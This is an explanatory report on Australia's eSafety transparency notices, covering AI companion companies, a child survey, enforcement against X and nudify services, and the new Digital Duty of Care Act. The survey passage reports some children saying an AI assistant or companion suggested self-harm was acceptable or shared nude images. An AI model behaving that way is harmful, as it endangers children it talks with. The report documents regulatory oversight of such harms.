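The survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 took place in 2026, after the period the notices covered. It found that 79% had used an AI assistant or an AI companion, and 8% had used a companion. eSafety estimates that this 8% represents about 200,000 children.

Children use AI assistants and AI companions in overlapping ways. Of the children who had used either, 54% had used one for what eSafety calls "companion-type purposes", such as asking for advice about a situation or talking about their feelings. The notices went only to companion companies, so they did not cover the general assistants that many children use in this way.

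In an eSafety statement, Inman Grant described AI companions as "entrapping and entrancing impressionable young minds". The survey's findings were more mixed. Among children who had used an assistant or a companion, 85% said it had made them feel something positive and 47% something negative. Three per cent said one had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them, and 4% said one had shared a nude image or video. These figures combine assistants and companions, so the rate for companions alone may be higher.

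### What the companies changed

Chub AI withdrew from Australia on 1 October 2025, two weeks before the formal notice. eSafety was already discussing the Expectations with the company, according to eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026), a file that includes its briefs for the budget hearings. eSafety still sent the notice because the company might return. Before it withdrew, Chub AI blocked explicit companions in Australia, but people who searched for some companions saw a message that included the words "Please use a VPN". A VPN can disguise a user's location, so it may also get round the company's block on the whole country.

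The other three companies told eSafety about changes after the notices. Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed the chat function for under-18s. It was also developing a way to detect negative emotions. Nomi added a hidden instruction for its companions to reject CSEA and not to encourage self-harm, and promised further age checks.

Chai said it stopped offering free access in Australia on 8 March 2026. It also began redirecting some harmful prompts in real time and improved its system for user reports. Requiring a subscription may deter some children, but it does not verify users' ages. The new codes on age-restricted material, which apply to AI companions, took effect on 9 March, so the notice may not have been Chai's only reason for acting.

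### Grok, ChatGPT and "nudify" services

eSafety's next transparency notices, in April 2026, went to games companies. Its staff expected senators to ask why Grok, the chatbot on X, and ChatGPT had not received one. Their prepared answer in eSafety's brief cited the general criteria for choosing recipients and the preference for small groups. It gave no reason specific to either chatbot, but left open the possibility of notices to more AI companies.

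eSafety had in fact already tried to use a notice to find out about Grok. X was among the companies that received the March 2024 notices on terrorism, and the questions covered Grok's safeguards against pro-terror material. X challenged the notice in the Administrative Review Tribunal, which sent the decision back to eSafety. The report published in March 2025 therefore has no answers from X.

When people began using Grok to make sexualised images of others, eSafety turned instead to the enforceable codes and standards. In January 2026 it said that complaints about such images had risen from almost none to several in a couple of weeks, and that it had written to X about its duties under those rules. The same month it opened an investigation into whether xAI, Grok's developer, had complied with one of the standards, according to eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026).

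It has taken the same approach to "nudify" services, which use AI to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Teenage boys have used publicly available photographs of girls to make sexualised deepfakes. By October 2026, enforcement had led eight of the most widely used nudify services to leave Australia or introduce age restrictions and stricter standards, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026). eSafety (2026) reported that three services that left in late 2025 later relaunched under a new owner, with mandatory age checks.

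When Parliament debated the digital duty of care, the lower house passed an amendment that would require services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The independent MP Kate Chaney proposed the amendment, and the government supported it. It would not ban children from using AI chatbots.

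## Whether compelled reports are complete, reliable and effective

Companies usually answer transparency notices, but some have answered late or left questions blank. The most serious dispute, with X, took more than three years to settle.

### The case against X

eSafety gave Twitter, Inc its notice in February 2023. On 15 March, two weeks before the deadline, Twitter, Inc merged into X Corp and stopped existing as a separate company. X Corp still sent in a report on time.

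The report had many gaps. Wheelahan listed five questions or parts of questions that X Corp had left blank although it could have answered them, and many more that it had answered only in part. The problems affected 14 of the 31 questions. According to eSafety, X had not said how long it took to respond to reports of CSEA or what it did to detect abuse in livestreams. X Corp addressed the gaps on 5 May, 37 days after the deadline.

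In October 2023 eSafety gave X an infringement notice for A$610,500, or A$16,500 for each of those 37 days. X could have ended the matter by paying, but it asked the Federal Court to review the fine and eSafety's reliance on the original notice. In December eSafety began penalty proceedings. X argued that the notice had bound only Twitter, Inc, so the obligation to answer had ended with the merger. If the court had agreed, other companies might have been able to escape a notice by restructuring before the deadline.

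X lost in October 2024, and the Full Federal Court rejected its appeal in July 2025, according to eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*. X then admitted the contravention and agreed on a penalty with eSafety. On 21 May 2026, Justice Wheelahan ordered X to pay A$650,000, plus A$100,000 towards eSafety's legal costs. The total was A$139,500 more than the fine X had refused to pay, excluding X's own legal costs.

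The maximum was A$687,500, so X paid about 95% of it. Wheelahan reasoned that a penalty for such a large company had to be near the maximum, or it would be "simply a cost of doing business". He accepted a small discount because the contravention was short, the notice was the first of its kind that Twitter had received, and answering it took a lot of time and resources, given the sensitive information involved and the way X stored its data.

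The case established that a merger does not cancel a notice, but it did not settle how hard a company must try to find a figure. The Act requires a company to answer only as far as it is "capable" of doing so. Wheelahan noted that the two sides could have argued about this at length, but they did not have to because X admitted the contravention. A company that omits information in future can still raise the point.

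### Google and Telegram

Google received its notice on CSEA at the same time as Twitter, and in October 2023 eSafety gave it a formal warning, which carries no fine. eSafety said Google had given generic answers to specific questions and combined figures for several services when asked about each one.

Telegram answered its March 2024 notice about five months late. In February 2025 eSafety gave it an infringement notice for A$957,780, more than eSafety had first demanded from X. eSafety's public list of its legal proceedings from February 2026 includes no case against Telegram. A company can end the matter by paying an infringement notice, but the lack of a case does not show that Telegram paid, because the regulator has to decide whether to go to court if a company refuses.

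A company can also comply fully and still leave out important information because it never collected it. Apple had not tracked how much abuse material its own tools found, and some AI companion companies had no error rates for their filters. Neither gap was necessarily illegal, so companies have little legal incentive to measure something that might embarrass them, though eSafety can publicly criticise them for not knowing.

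### Checking the answers

A complete report can still be wrong. A notice requires a company to describe its systems but does not let eSafety inspect them. Knowingly giving false information to a Commonwealth agency can be a crime, but someone must first discover that the information is false, and the company holds most of the evidence.

A company's answer can be true and still mislead. For example, a company may say that it uses a classifier on a service even if the classifier misses most of the abuse there. Two companies may also count different things under the same heading, as Discord and WhatsApp did when they reported how much abuse they had detected themselves.

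eSafety can compare a company's answers with its earlier ones and with complaints from the public. It can also test some features itself, as it did with Roblox's limits on contact between adults and children. This kind of test works well for privacy settings, which any user can see. It is much harder to test whether a service detects abuse images, because the obvious way to do so is to upload some.

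The regulator can also make mistakes. eSafety misdescribed the 258 user reports about Gemini, and Google, which had the underlying records, pointed out the error. Outside researchers had only eSafety's summary, so they had little chance of noticing it.

In a November 2026 statement covered by Telecompaper, Inman Grant called for regulators to have stronger technical skills and powers to examine platforms and AI systems independently. She argued that regulators need to see more of the underlying systems, processes and outcomes. Her argument applies to her own notices because they depend mainly on what companies choose to report about themselves.

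### Whether notices change what companies do

Several companies improved their safeguards after receiving notices, but it is harder to tell whether the notices caused the improvements. Microsoft and Google extended their hash matching, Discord began blocking links to known abuse material, and Snap responded to user reports much faster.

Bad publicity from eSafety's first periodic report can't explain the improvements in the second, such as Snap's faster responses or Microsoft's wider scanning. eSafety published the first report in August 2025, after the period covered by the second had ended. The notices may still have helped in other ways. Companies knew that eSafety would publish their answers, and some had already been covered in its critical reports of 2022 and 2023. An employee who has to write "no" on an official form may also find it easier to persuade managers to fix the problem.

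Publication is more likely to have prompted changes made in the second half of 2025, when Google switched on its video matching and Microsoft introduced its detection tool for Teams calls. But large companies plan such tools well in advance, so even these may have been under way before August.

There is also no comparison group, because only companies that receive a notice have to answer its questions. eSafety gave all eight periodic notices on the same day. If it had staggered them, researchers could have checked whether each company improved after its own notice or whether they all improved at about the same time. eSafety also tends to choose companies with known weaknesses, which have the most room to improve anyway.

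Companies were also under pressure from other laws. Australia's enforceable standards on unlawful material took effect in December 2024, between the first and second reporting periods, and carry much higher penalties than failing to report. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) notes that the European Union and the United Kingdom had passed similar online safety laws in 2022 and 2023. A company that extends its scanning worldwide may be responding to any of these laws.

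Some changes seem more specific to Australia. Skype ran its video-call tool only in certain regions, including Australia, and Meta began using its new grooming classifiers on Instagram messages to protect children in Australia. These changes suggest that Australian pressure had some effect, but not how much was due to the notices rather than the standards.

Many gaps remained after three rounds of questions. *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech's response to child sexual abuse* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that Apple, Meta, Google and others still had significant weaknesses. Many platforms had declined to fix serious gaps, such as the lack of language analysis to spot well-known extortion scripts, according to AdNews' *eSafety Commissioner* (2026). Companies made most of their progress in matching known images and videos, where the tools are cheap, accurate and widely available.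 They moved much less on new material and private conversations, where the tools cost more, make more mistakes or raise privacy concerns. The threat of an embarrassing report may be enough to make companies match known material but not to make them address these harder problems.

### Objections to the scheme

The most common criticism is that a company faces no fine for failing to meet an Expectation. *Digital duty of care* (2026), by the law firm Mallesons, calls the Expectations "non-binding". eSafety answers that enforcement comes through the codes and standards, but these do not cover some harms, such as the sexual extortion of adults.

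An independent review of the Online Safety Act found that the codes and the unenforceable Expectations had brought some protection but were no longer enough, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*. The review recommended a duty of care instead. It assessed the whole legal framework and did not measure what the notices had achieved.

Companies also object to the burden. X and eSafety jointly told the court that answering the 2023 notice took significant time and resources, and companies with periodic notices had to report four times in two years. But a company does not have to give information it cannot provide, and many of the questions cover things a well-run safety team should already know. The burden is heavier for small companies. Nomi had only seven employees when it had to answer detailed questions about its models, filters and staff.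 The review suggested matching legal requirements to a service's number of users and level of risk.

The privacy objection is that repeated questions about scanning put pressure on companies to inspect private messages. A notice cannot order a company to scan, and a company can answer that it has chosen not to in order to protect privacy. But eSafety usually presents such an answer as a gap, so companies face pressure even without a legal order.

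Others worry about how far the Commissioner's questions can reach. In *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026), the Institute of Public Affairs, an Australian think tank, criticised a bill to enforce the social media ban for under-16s and warned of "regulatory fishing expeditions". The same concern applies to any broad power to demand information.

X challenged its March 2024 notice about terrorist material, disputing whether the Commissioner could ask specific questions and whether she could focus them on one type of harm. According to eSafety, the Administrative Review Tribunal decided that she can ask questions but must frame them by reference to the Expectations. This limits her questions, but fairly loosely, because the Expectations cover most aspects of online safety.

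### The digital duty of care

Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. The government does not have a majority in the Senate, so it made a deal with the Greens, and the bill passed there by 36 votes to 23. The House of Representatives then approved it by 97 to 43.

The main change is a legal duty on companies to prevent harm, with penalties if they fail. They must find and reduce the risks of harmful content, protect under-18s from material such as pornography, and assess their risks in writing every year, according to Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*. The Greens' amendments raised the maximum penalty from the government's proposed A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue.

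The Greens' deal also gave people a way to sue. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, said the original plan gave people who had already suffered harm no dedicated right to compensation. She argued that fines alone may not change the behaviour of the largest companies (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*).

The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), published in September, would repeal Part 4 of the Online Safety Act, which contains the Expectations and the power to issue transparency notices. It would also repeal the system of codes and standards, and give the Commissioner a new power to require "transparency reports". The table compares the two powers.

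| | Current notices | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How far the company met the Expectations | How safe the service is for Australians, including how well its safeguards work |
| Period covered by each report | 6 to 24 months | 6 to 24 months |
| Publication | eSafety publishes summaries | eSafety could publish the full report or a summary, without confidential or personal information |
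| Maximum penalty for not reporting | 500 penalty units | 6,000 penalty units |

A court can multiply both penalties by five for a company. Under the draft, the maximum penalty for failing to report would be about A$10.9 million, a tenth of the A$109 million proposed for breaching the duty itself.

Several parts of the draft address weaknesses in the current notices. The Commissioner could ask how a company performs against set benchmarks, which would make companies easier to compare. She could also require a whole class of services to publish information on their websites, such as how many moderators they employ and how long they typically take to resolve complaints. Before requiring a transparency report, she would have to consider the burden on the company.

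The draft would also give her more ways to check the answers. She could demand documents or question people under oath about whether a company was complying with the duty. Anyone who refused could face up to 12 months in prison. She and approved university researchers could use accounts with false identities, called "sock puppets", to see how a service treats its users. Researchers could also get access to company data under rules the government would write later.

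These powers partly meet what Inman Grant asked for in November. Test accounts show what a user sees and documents show what a company has written down, but neither lets the regulator run its own tests on a company's detection software.

Under the draft, the duty requires no action on "lawful communications occurring in private solely between consenting adults". A company could also weigh the loss of privacy when deciding which measures are reasonably practicable. This does not settle the dispute over encryption, because a company that cannot read a message cannot tell whether it is a lawful exchange between adults or an attempt to extort a child.

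The final Act may differ from the draft. The House amended the bill, and the Greens won further changes. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's November report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), still included transparency measures, investigative powers, data access for researchers and sock puppet accounts among the bill's main provisions.

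Under the draft, the duty would begin and the Expectations would be repealed 12 months after the bill received royal assent and became law. On that timetable, the Expectations would stay in force until at least late November 2027, and eSafety could keep issuing notices under them. The draft's transitional rules do not mention existing notices, so it is unclear whether a company would have to answer one that was still open when the repeal took effect. This uncertainty would not affect the eight periodic notices, because the last answers were due in August 2026. Companies could probably still face penalties for earlier failures to report, since Australian law normally preserves liability for breaches before a repeal.

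It is also uncertain who will use the new powers, and for how long. Inman Grant is leaving. McConvey reported in October that the government could turn eSafety into a committee to enforce the duty, although the September draft kept a single Commissioner. ABC News reported that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador, David Brat, warned that vague definitions of harm and very large penalties would push platforms to remove lawful speech.

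Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Parliament in October that the law would give Australians more choice over what they see, including which feeds they use, Smalley reported. iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech* reports that eSafety dismissed the warning by arguing that internet companies depend on engagement to make money. That dependence gives platforms a reason to keep popular posts online, but they also have a strong reason to remove anything doubtful, because they could be fined 5% of global revenue.
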